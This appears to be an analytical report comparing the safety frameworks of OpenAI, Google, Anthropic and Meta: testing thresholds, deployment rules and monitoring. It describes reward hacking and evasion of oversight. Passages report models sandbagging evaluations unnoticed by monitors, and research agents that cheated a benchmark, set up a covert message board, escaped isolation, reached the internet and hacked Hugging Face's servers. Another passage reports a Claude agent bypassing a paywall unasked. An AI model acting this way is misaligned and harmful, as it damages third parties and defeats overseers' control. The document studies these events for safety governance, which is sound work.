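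How well a margin works for misuse depends mostly on how many points improved scaffolding adds to a model's scores in the dangerous areas themselves. If it usually adds a few points, developers can cover the gain with a modest margin and keep releasing models on the grounds that they lack the dangerous capability. If it often adds 30, a margin large enough to cover the gain would put many models over the threshold, and their developers would have to rely on safeguards instead.

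A developer also needs a plan for what to do if its margin turns out to be too small. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, if a released model proved more capable than the tests had shown and could pass the dangerous-capability evaluations, the company would stop offering it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. OpenAI says it monitors new elicitation techniques and will reassess its evaluations "as needed", which leaves open what would happen to a model already in use.

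## Whether dangerous capabilities can be measured

A safety margin on a test score helps only if the test measures the danger. OpenAI gives a capability its closest attention only if the resulting risk is plausible, severe, new (people could not cause the same harm with the tools of 2021), either immediate or impossible to remedy, and "measurable". A risk is measurable if OpenAI can build or adopt tests of abilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm".

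### Dangers without a good test

Biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement meet all five conditions. OpenAI calls them Tracked Categories. It tests for them at every deployment its framework covers and prepares safeguards for models that cross a threshold. It puts five other areas in a lighter group called Research Categories:

- carrying out long sequences of actions without human direction
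- underperforming in safety tests
- surviving, replicating and resisting shutdown
- undermining safeguards
- helping people make nuclear or radiological weapons

For these areas, OpenAI promises to study the threat, work on better tests and share summaries of its findings where feasible. Some areas are included because nobody can yet measure them rigorously, and others because they would mainly weaken protections against other threats.

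OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons into the lighter group in April 2025. One reason was that much of the necessary information is secret, so the company can't fully study the subject outside a classified setting. It also noted that a bomb-maker would need fissile material and specialised equipment, which suggests the danger is smaller. But the lack of a good test alone would have kept nuclear weapons off the main list, however great the danger.

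Meta similarly includes a risk only if it can define and simulate a threat scenario. It leaves out nuclear weapons, AI-controlled drone swarms, the gradual loss of human oversight and AI systems that copy themselves out of the company's control. Meta thinks all of these may prove catastrophic, but considers the available tests "too nascent" to include them.

These lists of risks therefore depend partly on how good the available tests are. A better test could lead OpenAI to make self-replication a Tracked Category, even if no model had become more dangerous. Until then, OpenAI can truthfully report that a model is below High in every Tracked Category, and readers may wrongly assume that this covers self-replication.

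The condition is reasonable, though, because a threshold that nobody can test for would either never apply or apply whenever somebody felt worried. OpenAI also gives some of the Research Categories practical consequences, but only once a model has reached High in a Tracked Category, which OpenAI can measure. The company must then report on its safeguards against misalignment, and those safeguards must withstand any ability the model has to undermine them.

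### From a proxy test to a decision

OpenAI's proxy tests for biological weapons cover five stages, from the initial idea to the release of the agent, and include questions about how to fix problems in the laboratory. The company also tests whether a model can use relevant tools, for instance to order materials online.

OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance, which are scores that suggest a model may have reached the capability threshold. If every score is lower, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action. If the group wants more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as an expert's attempt to misuse the model or a study in a real laboratory. The group then judges all the evidence, including how robust the tests were, and the company's leaders make the final decision.

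Meta publishes more of its numbers. It tests models on simple hacking challenges, each with a single target and few defences, and allows ten tries at each. If a model scores below 75% in every category, Meta doesn't require harder tests. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it "high" and won't deploy it in that setting until the harder tests are complete. The model keeps the "high" rating if, for example, it completes one attack on a simulated corporate network within ten tries without setting off an alarm, or produces a working exploit for a critical flaw in popular software.

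The provisional rating is a sensible precaution, since it keeps unfinished testing from counting in a model's favor. The 75% figure is harder to assess, because Meta offers it as an example and doesn't explain the choice. A model that solves 74% of the simple challenges clearly has some skill, yet Meta can clear it without testing it on a realistic network.

Meta also doesn't give a minimum number of challenges. If a category has 20 and the model solves 14, it scores 70%, but its score on a very large set of similar challenges could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. A test that small can't reliably show whether the model is above or below the threshold.

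OpenAI wants its tests to have "high precision and high recall". High precision means that the tests raise few false alarms, and high recall means that they catch most models that have the dangerous capability. To measure recall, a developer needs several models that it knows from another source to be dangerous, so that it can count how many the tests catch. By September 2026, OpenAI had placed only one model at its Critical level, which is too few to calculate a meaningful detection rate.

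### No success in 100 tries

One success is enough to show that a model can do something, provided the task was realistic and the model hadn't memorised the answer. Showing that it can't is much harder, but a release without special protections depends on it. Meta says its tests are designed to "validate the absence of risk".

Suppose a model attempts a dangerous task 100 times and always fails. If its true success rate is *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no success is (1 − *p*)^100. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result, we can look for the *p* at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

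(1 − *p*)^100 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

If a model fails a task in all 100 test attempts, evaluators can say with 95% confidence that its true success rate is no higher than about 3%. More generally, after *n* failures and no successes, the upper bound is about 3/*n*. But if people later make 10,000 similar attempts, a 3% rate would produce about 300 successes.

| Attempts, all failures | Highest plausible success rate (95% confidence) | Successes this could mean in 10,000 real attempts |
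|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 2,600 |
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The true rate may well be zero. The figures show only what the test could not rule out. They also assume that real attempts resemble the test, but an attacker with better tools might have a higher rate.

Running many trials is expensive. At the $1,000 per attempt that Anthropic allowed in 2023, 100 attempts would cost $100,000 and 30,000 would cost $30 million. Automated hacking tasks can be much cheaper, but a laboratory study with human volunteers can't include thousands of people.

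### When models pass every test

A test can rule out a dangerous ability only if some models fail it. Anthropic announced its rewritten policy in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* in February 2026, and said there that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly and easily. The company placed these models in a "zone of ambiguity", close to a threshold but not definitely over it. Passing a knowledge test doesn't show that a model could guide a novice through weeks of laboratory work. But once a model passes, the developer can no longer cite the test as evidence that the model is safe.

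OpenAI had the same problem measuring hacking ability. Its Astra model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The flaws were already public, so OpenAI worried about contamination, meaning that Astra might have seen relevant material in training. The score could therefore reflect hacking skill, recall of training material, or both.

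The company built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while producing far less text. It also found two flaws that nobody had disclosed and used them in an attack. Finding them was more informative than the perfect score, because Astra couldn't have memorised them.

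This solution won't last long, however, because the flaws will end up in training data and OpenAI will need new ones. The test also uses only 20 flaws, which is too few to measure a small difference between two models.

### When a model holds back

A low score shows little about a model's capabilities if the model deliberately did badly. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported, when GPT-6 Astra was released on 3 September, that the model could underperform in evaluations without the company's monitors noticing. Those monitors read the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Astra controls this reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and is less likely to include anything incriminating.

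OpenAI's researchers had mostly pushed Astra to evade the monitors. In the company's other tests, Astra was less likely than its predecessor to violate safety restrictions. The finding is therefore evidence that Astra can hide its abilities, but not that it does so without being pushed.

When a model fails a hacking task, evaluators can normally take the failure more seriously if its written reasoning shows an honest effort. That reasoning counts for less if the model can fake effort, which weakens the case for ruling out a capability. But a model can't produce a working attack on a browser by underperforming, so the evidence that Astra is very good at hacking doesn't depend on its honesty.

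One of Meta's loss-of-control scenarios is that a model's behaviour in tests consistently fails to predict its behaviour in use. Meta first checks whether a model can change its performance on important tests when the evaluation is designed to bring this out. If so, Meta then checks whether the model can recognise a test and adapt to it without the monitors noticing. Meta also keeps some of its tests away from the teams that train the models, so that training is less likely to prepare a model for them.

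A model that is good at hiding its abilities might hide that skill too. Meta deals with this by treating a model as able to evade detection if staff "cannot rule out" with reasonable confidence that it is.

### Good on average and uneven in detail

A test can mislead even when the model isn't holding back. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 elementary questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

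The five leading models got 96% to 98% of answers right on a single try. A stricter measure estimates how often a model would answer all four variants in a group correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 85.8% on it. Small gaps between models also widened. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try, but 29.4 points behind when every answer had to be right.

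None of these questions concerns weapons or hacking. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during development, so the results exaggerate how often models fail at easy tasks in general. People also made mistakes, with individual human answers to the original question in each group right 90.8% of the time.

The study is still useful to people who design safety tests, because it shows how much a result can depend on the exact question. In one group of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same variant. The models got that variant wrong in 78 of 108 tries, but got the other three variants wrong in only 11 of 324. An evaluator who used only the difficult variant would have concluded that most of the models couldn't solve this kind of puzzle. When a model fails a dangerous task, evaluators should try several versions of the task before concluding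 that the model can't do it.

Models also tended to be more accurate on the kinds of question that people found harder. Across 19 kinds of question, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64. Human volunteers did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always get right, and much better on counting objects, where models often fail.

Meta gives realistic hacking tests only to models that do well on simple ones, which relies on the questionable assumption that tasks that look harder to people are also harder for models. This assumption is more likely to hold within hacking than across puzzles and pictures, because a complex attack usually contains many simple steps. Meta could still check it by giving every model a few of the harder tests.

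Which score matters depends on the threat. Someone looking for flaws in a copy of a program needs only one success, so a model's occasional mistakes matter little. A novice who follows a model's instructions through a 16-step laboratory procedure, with no way of noticing an error, needs every step to be right. If the model is right 97% of the time at each step, and the errors are independent, the whole procedure will be correct only about 61% of the time.

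An unreliable model may therefore be less dangerous in biology than its average score suggests, as a developer might argue, but this protection can disappear quickly. On the measure that requires 16 correct answers, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 49.7% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%. Users can also make an existing model more reliable by increasing its reasoning effort, which raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score from 63.1% to 80.5%.

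### Arguments in place of fixed tests

In October 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance and instead required its staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It explained that predefined tests could miss new risks or be stricter than the real danger required. It added that its most accurate tests had come to change too often for advance board approval to be practical.

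In 2026 Anthropic applied the same thinking to protections, because it had come to see fixed lists of controls for future models as "overly rigid". It now recommends that AI developers make a strong argument that, for example, small groups won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using a model or stealing its weights.

An argument can include evidence that a single test leaves out, as well as reasons why a saturated quiz matters little or a failure in the laboratory matters a great deal. But an argument written after the results are in leaves more room for wishful thinking. A developer that has published a pass mark will have a hard time explaining away a model that exceeds it.

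Under Anthropic's old policy, crossing a higher threshold would have required very expensive protections or even a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed. Anthropic has been fairly open about this incentive and, according to GovAI, gave it as one of its reasons for rewriting the policy. Less severe requirements should make it easier to report a crossing honestly. Anthropic also says that independent bodies would ideally judge such arguments.

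### Twenty-five days of doubt

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal test results and expert opinion. Before the remaining tests were finished, it restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened protection of its weights, monitored everything Astra did as an agent, and paused internal work that fell short of the new security requirements.

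By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. In tests led by experts, the model had broken out of a well-protected browser and run commands on the computer running it. It had also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

Even with this evidence, applying OpenAI's threshold required judgment. The threshold refers to attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems", and the company described successes against one browser and one operating system, in addition to its automated tests. It was reasonable to infer that Astra could attack many others, but OpenAI hadn't shown this directly.

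If OpenAI had waited for that evidence, it would have introduced the stricter controls up to 25 days later. The episode shows that a developer can act before resolving its doubts, though one case can't show how often such early warnings turn out to be right.

Developers had done much the same in biology a year earlier. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all put stronger safeguards on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models could help with biological weapons.

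### Whether doubt should count as crossing the line

The main argument for this practice follows from the frameworks' own reasoning. A developer that can't show that a model lacks a dangerous ability loses its reason for leaving out the special protections.

The costs of the two possible mistakes are also very unequal. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has the dangerous ability. If it does, suppose that there is a 1% chance of a disaster that safeguards would have prevented, with damage of $200 billion. The expected loss from leaving the safeguards out is

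0.05 × 0.01 × $200 billion = $100 million

On these invented figures, safeguards would be worthwhile if they cost less than $100 million, even though the model is 95% likely to be harmless.

The practice also gives developers more reason to test carefully. If a developer had to add protections only after demonstrating a danger, it could avoid them by not looking very hard. When it has to add them unless it can rule the danger out, careless testing can leave it adding protections that better tests might have shown to be unnecessary.

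Legitimate users bear most of the burden of Astra's restrictions. OpenAI warned that the extra checks would sometimes slow or stop harmless tasks, including some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company admitted its limits would also prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing their own vulnerabilities. If attackers have other capable models, this leaves defenders worse off.

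A second drawback is that the precaution does little to persuade anyone else. Anthropic added safeguards when its biology results were ambiguous, but found that its uncertainty made a "weak external case" for joint action by the industry. A company that says it can't rule out a danger will sound less urgent to a government than one that has demonstrated the danger.

The developer then has to rely on its safeguards, which are also hard to measure. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its restrictions on hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would get past the refusals at least once about 59% of the time. OpenAI has other layers of protection, so this isn't the chance of a successful attack. But Bengio and colleagues reported that, in 2025, sophisticated attackers with ten tries could still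 get around models' safeguards about half the time.

Taken literally, "cannot rule out" would also apply to every model, because no finite number of failures can prove that a success rate is zero. Developers would need to say in advance how much doubt they will accept. For example, a company could treat a capability as absent only if it was 95% confident that the model would succeed in fewer than one attempt in 1,000. That would take about 3,000 attempts with no successes, which would cost $3 million at Anthropic's old allowance of $1,000 each. A large developer could afford this for the few tasks that matter most, but it would have to vary the tasks and use a version of the model that didn't refuse them. Where it can't test on that scale, as with a novice's work in a real laboratory, it would have to add the safeguards or explain why a weaker standard is good enough.

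## Deployment as the point where risk begins

A developer that decides a model needs safeguards must also decide when they have to be in place. OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it deploys a model at its High threshold, and it requires safeguards during development for a model at its Critical threshold, whether or not it plans a release. The other frameworks also tie many of their rules to deployment, so it matters what counts as deployment.

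### Internal and external deployment

Google defines an external deployment as a release to anyone outside the company, from a small private group to the general public. In an internal deployment, only Google employees can use the model. Google calls an internal deployment high-risk if it could enable a severe threat. Its examples are using the model to build the company's security infrastructure and to automate AI research.

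Meta distinguishes five kinds of deployment. An internal deployment is for Meta's staff only. A limited deployment gives a final version to vetted outsiders, and a controlled deployment gives a model to a small percentage of a product's users. A closed release makes the model widely available in Meta's products, while an open release publishes its weights. Meta counts evaluation as part of development, so testing a model is not a deployment.

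OpenAI and Anthropic distinguish internal from external use in less detail.

The case for treating internal and external deployment differently depends on the danger. A criminal who wants help with a weapon needs access to the model, so Google requires deployment measures against misuse only for external deployments. It considers background checks and access restrictions enough to prevent misuse by its own employees. AI research that runs too fast, or a model that undermines its overseers, could do harm without any outside users, so for these dangers Google also requires deployment measures for high-risk internal use, though not for "further development". Meta expects loss of control to be about equally likely in every kind of deployment, including internal deployment.

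The table shows the main protections for a model that has reached one of the developer's thresholds. Training and testing share a row because the frameworks mostly treat them together.

| Stage | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | Security controls at High; broader safeguards at Critical | Security for the weights | Security controls | Tighter access to the weights; at Critical, development continues only if the risk is acceptable |
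| Internal use | At High in hacking, safeguards against misalignment if the use is large-scale | Deployment measures for high-risk uses, but only against research and misalignment risks | Public analysis if the model's risks are well above those already analysed | Regular risk assessments |
| Limited release | As for general release, but vetting users can count as a safeguard | As for general release, but Google may skip the capability assessment for trusted testers | No separate rule | Safeguards, but no public report |
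| General release | Safeguards against misuse | Deployment measures, plus a safety case at critical levels | Safeguards against misuse; Risk Report | Safeguards and a public report |
| Open weights | Also tests with fine-tuning | Deployment measures, but possibly weaker security | No separate rule | Also tests with fine-tuning; safeguards that withstand further training |

Anthropic's Risk Reports cover every model the company has deployed publicly. They cover an internal model only if Anthropic has determined that it could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of models in an earlier report. At a minimum, this includes any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic determines this between reports, it will publish an analysis within 30 days.

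The 30 days start when Anthropic makes the determination, which could be long after its staff began using the model. In the next Risk Report, Anthropic must also discuss whether its decision to use the model still seems reasonable. But if an internal model were much better at designing biological weapons and no riskier in other ways, Anthropic would not have to include it in a report until it released the model.

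Meta regularly assesses the risks of internal use and gives the authorities a summary "as appropriate". It doesn't promise to publish these assessments.

Concentrating protections at release makes sense if a model can't affect the outside world while the developer is testing it. The developer also needs to know who will use the released model and under what conditions, and to be able to restrict or withdraw it if something goes wrong.

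### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into another company's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the events back to May, when the company was training several research models that it didn't plan to release. In many of the runs, the agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

Some of the agents' tasks were impossible because they depended on files the agents couldn't reach. On 12 May, an agent left a note in a shared software service, asking other agents for a missing file. Others found such notes and added their own, turning the service into an improvised message board. By 26 May, agents had used the same service to get onto the internet. Around that time, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and also noticed cases of forbidden internet access.

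OpenAI's technical report describes two more warnings. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a hacking evaluation whose agents were using the message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the service and caused an outage. OpenAI then discovered that agents had gained administrator access to the service, took it offline and blocked the weaknesses it had found. The leaders of the response still didn't understand the significance of the message board, and hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July.

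The next day, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High for hacking. Others ran on an internal research model of similar scale, and those agents did most of the damage.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reconstructed what happened over the following days. They found that about 1,200 agents joined a new message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

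On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shared them on the board. By the next afternoon, agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 production servers, obtained a limited amount of internal data and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was affected. Meanwhile, the agents had turned to OpenAI's systems. On 19 July they gained administrator access to a research cluster, and an alert that day prompted an investigation. On 20 July the investigation connected OpenAI to the attack, and OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

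Agents running on a third model also got administrator access to OpenAI's systems on 19 July, using material the earlier agents had left behind. This model was from the same family as Astra but had different post-training. OpenAI says Astra itself played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The attack started as an attempt to cheat on the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks. But they expected the automated scorer to check how they had found each answer, so they looked for ways to fool it.

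Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the agents' search for ready-made solutions. Either way, the attack was pointless, because OpenAI's scorer didn't run the check the agents were trying to get around.

The independent investigation had a narrow scope. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, focused on the period from 7 to 13 July, and didn't examine OpenAI's plans to prevent another incident. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but the researchers said they had noted any omission that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment from OpenAI for the work.

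### When the test is riskier than the product

The harm came before any release. OpenAI had no plans to release the main model involved, so a rule that applied only at release would never have covered it.

It also came from a test that OpenAI runs to decide which safeguards its models need. Such tests aim to draw out a model's full abilities, so in ExploitGym OpenAI let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow and left out the safeguards it uses with customers. A good test of dangerous capability therefore tends to use a model when it is most capable and least restrained, which is reasonable only if the surrounding system can contain it.

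After the incident, OpenAI measured how often models tried to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, models could be over 100 times less likely to try this when they ran with the instructions and software from OpenAI's products than without them.

OpenAI already had monitors that read agents' written reasoning. It used them on most of its internal coding agents and many of its large training runs, but hadn't connected them to these evaluations. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic because OpenAI had improved the monitors with the incident in mind.

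It isn't clear that any of the four frameworks would have required monitoring in this test. OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment of a model with High hacking ability, but it doesn't say whether tens of thousands of agents in an evaluation count as a deployment. Google exempts further development from its deployment measures. Anthropic's condition for internal models concerns what it must analyse and publish, and meeting it wouldn't by itself have stopped the agents. Meta's Critical threshold covers dangers that arise during development, but somebody would first have had to determine that the model had reached it.

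OpenAI warned in its April 2025 framework that a model with High hacking ability and long-range autonomy might get past sandboxing (running a program in an isolated environment) and monitoring. This, it said, could compromise its ability to "track and mitigate all other risks".

The damage fell far short of the frameworks' definition of severe harm. Nobody died, and OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its customers' data. Catastrophic misuse may still usually require a release, as the frameworks assume.

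Containment did not limit the damage, since the agents had already reached the internet and taken over servers at two companies. The harm stayed fairly small largely because the agents were trying to get a better test score. A developer can't rely on the next group of agents to have an equally harmless goal.

The incident is evidence against assuming that a model is contained just because it is being tested. OpenAI had given supposedly isolated agents access to a shared service that was connected to the internet, and its staff missed warnings for weeks. Better isolation and a faster response would have helped, so the incident doesn't prove that containment is impossible.

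### A trusted tester with the wrong settings

A model can cause harm during outside testing, even when the developer knows who the tester is and what it plans to do. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (August 2026) reported that a model Meta was developing had hacked a third party's system. The model had reached the internet because an independent testing company had misconfigured its setup.

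Meta knew the user in this case, but that didn't guarantee the conditions of use. Its framework also doesn't clearly cover a model still in development that another company is running, because a limited deployment involves a final version.

Google may skip its usual capability assessment when it gives a model to a small number of trusted testers, if its internal governance body finds the remaining risk acceptable. This makes sense if the main worry is misuse by testers, but less so if the model might get out of their computers, because honest testers can still have poor security. When OpenAI restricted Astra on 7 August, it said it would give outside testers recommended security controls for high-risk evaluations. A framework could make such controls a condition of access.

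In a general release, the developer knows much less about its users. The distillation campaigns Anthropic reported, for example, used thousands of fraudulent accounts. Developers can still estimate how most customers will use a model, and they can monitor their own services. But they can't assume that the name on an account identifies the person using it.

By mid-August, every major AI lab had reported cyber incidents, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

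### Taking a model back

When a model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can restrict or withdraw it quickly. OpenAI began removing its sycophantic GPT-4o update three days after the rollout finished. A developer can also start with a few users and expand access as it learns more, which makes the first release less consequential.

OpenAI released gpt-oss with open weights, so if it discovered that the model was much more dangerous than its tests had shown, it couldn't recall the copies that people had already downloaded. An open release therefore has to be safe against attacks that people will invent later, not just until the developer can respond, as with a closed release.

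The frameworks partly account for this by requiring stronger tests before an open release. But if those tests are wrong, the developer can't make up for the mistake by monitoring the model after release, as it can with a closed model. It should therefore demand stronger evidence before publishing weights, even if a closed version of the same model has caused no trouble. Theft of the weights creates the same problem without any decision to release them, which is why Google and OpenAI require security for the weights much earlier than most other protections.

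Withdrawing a model can be difficult even inside one company, because the developer has to know where every copy is. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work involving the family of research models behind the attack and locking the weights. On 29 July they found another checkpoint from the family, which had little traffic, and shut that down too.

### OpenAI's pause and new monitoring

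Right after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided case by case what could resume. On 18 August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. During the pause, its staff strengthened the research environments, attacked them to look for weaknesses, and extended monitoring.

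OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It wanted to carry out smaller-scale training and evaluations first, to check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. It also kept many uses of Astra paused and gave priority to moving safety and alignment research to the secure environments.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety concerns. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction" to the Hugging Face attack alone. Astra's hacking ability was the other main reason.

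The new monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It also covers every other use of Astra with tools. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning.

OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system identifying a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Up to an hour could pass before anyone stops the agents. During the July incident, agents exchanged more than 500 messages and files an hour on average. OpenAI says it is working towards automatic shutdown for severe cases.

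Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of whatever OpenAI monitors. This would add about $2 million to a set of evaluations that costs $10 million to run, which is expensive, but a company that already spends $10 million on evaluations could probably afford it.

These changes go further than the Preparedness Framework, which requires broad safeguards during development only for models that have reached Critical or are likely to. The new monitoring starts at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High. OpenAI acknowledged that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". In April 2025, it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it was still using the April 2025 version when it assessed Astra.

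On 26 August, OpenAI reported that some research was slowly resuming and that the largest run was still on hold. It released Astra on 3 September, just over two weeks after announcing the pause. The company therefore gained time to improve its research environments without delaying its main product for long.

### Keeping the release gate and adding earlier ones

Release is still a good time for a thorough safety decision. Access to a model may grow from a few thousand employees to hundreds of millions of users, some of whom will want to cause harm. Outsiders, who usually can't see a training run, can also see a release and ask for the evidence behind it.

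Specific people are also responsible for a release decision. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk decides whether to approve a model for deployment. At OpenAI, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. If a company replaced this decision with a general duty to manage risk at all times, it might be harder to tell who had failed when something went wrong. A company that wants to launch a product also has a strong reason to finish the required tests.

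The July incident shows what can happen when earlier decisions lack this clarity. On 27 June, on-call staff decided that a run could continue. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, although senior staff didn't understand what the agents had been doing. OpenAI now promises clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which would in effect bring the main advantage of a release gate to an earlier stage.

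Developers could add an approval gate before a model first uses tools in training or testing. The approver would have to confirm that the environment was isolated, monitoring was running and staff could stop the agents quickly. Restarting after a serious incident would need similar approval, and the approver would have to know what caused the incident. Google and OpenAI already have partial gates for internal use, which they could extend to large evaluations.

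An early gate applies before anyone has tested the model. If protections depend on test results, the developer may run the most dangerous test before it knows that protections are needed. A developer can avoid this problem by judging the new model from similar ones. Meta already compares each new model with a "reference class" of existing models from the start of development. The research model that led the attack was about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol, so OpenAI could have assumed before testing that the research model had High hacking ability.

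Requiring approval for every run would be impractical because a large developer may start thousands. Staff could instead approve a standard environment for a whole class of models and review only the exceptions. Even so, OpenAI says its new security requirements have caused considerable costs and delays, including delays to some safety research.

A requirement that applied only to dangerous-capability tests would also give developers a reason to run fewer of them. The July agents first learned to share messages and reach the internet during ordinary training, so skipping ExploitGym wouldn't have removed the danger. The requirement should therefore apply whenever a sufficiently capable model uses tools, whether the developer is training, testing or deploying it.

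## Agents that act on their own, in groups and as a research workforce

OpenAI's new monitors are designed to detect agents that do something dangerous without being asked. Most thresholds in the safety frameworks instead concern models that make it easier for a person to cause harm intentionally.

The frameworks measure this by uplift. That suits an assistant that only answers questions, because nothing happens until a person asks, and the person still has to do the work. The developer of such an assistant doesn't need to know what the model would do if left alone.

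An agent that runs for hours with passwords and an internet connection can cause harm that no person intended, so evaluators have no person whose abilities they could compare with and without the model. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) links to a small example. During an internal statistics project at Anthropic, Claude requested an access token and got around a paywall to collect vote counts from Georgia, which nobody had asked it to do. Anthropic says that Claude didn't reach any individual voter's records. Requesting a token takes little skill, so a test of hacking ability would not have predicted this.

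The risk from an agent acting on its own depends on several things at once:

expected incidents = tasks × chance of a harmful attempt × chance that it works × chance that oversight misses it

Suppose a company gives its agents 10 million tasks a year. The agents attempt something harmful once in 100,000 tasks, 90% of the attempts would succeed unless stopped, and monitors miss 10% of them. The company should expect 10,000,000 × 0.00001 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 9 incidents a year. The expected number would be zero if the agents couldn't do the harmful thing at all, so capability is still worth testing first. Once a model is capable, the number depends on its propensities and the oversight around it.

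### Where propensity enters the frameworks

When OpenAI selects safeguards, it considers a malicious user and a misaligned model separately. Against malicious users, its staff can argue that the model refuses, that monitors would catch misuse, or that only trusted people have access. For a misaligned model, OpenAI lists five other possible arguments:

- the model can't carry out the harmful task alone
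- it applies human values even in new situations
- it follows instructions that rule out the harm
- people or other AI systems would catch it in time
- the surrounding software denies it the access it would need

Only the arguments about values and instructions depend on propensity. For oversight, OpenAI suggests a test that doesn't require measuring propensity. Testers train an agent to be hostile, or pretend to be one themselves, and check how often the monitors catch the attempts. If the monitors catch nearly everything a hostile agent tries, how often a real agent would try matters less.

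Google's tracked level for stealth and situational awareness also depends first on a model's abilities. A model reaches it when it can discover relevant facts about its setting and get around basic oversight, to the point where Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Google then periodically assesses the remaining risk and can take propensity into account. If the risk from internal use is unacceptable, Google adds safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning in high-risk work.

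Meta includes propensity in its thresholds, since its risk levels can depend on tests of what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. Its loss-of-control scenarios include an AI system that disables its monitors and one that adapts its behaviour to avoid them. But the factors it lists as enabling these scenarios are all abilities, such as detecting monitoring. Meta also says it will publish a description of how its models should behave, covering matters such as honesty and acceptance of shutdown, and report how well each model matches it.

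Anthropic's row on misaligned systems in high-stakes settings covers AI systems with extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. A system reaches the threshold if it could plausibly carry out sabotage that permanently and substantially raises the odds of a later catastrophe. Anthropic asks only whether it could do so "if directed toward this goal", so a perfectly well-behaved system can still reach the threshold. The developer would then argue that the system is safe using some mix of access limits, monitoring, evidence that it lacks the ability, and evidence that it lacks the propensity to deceive or sabotage.

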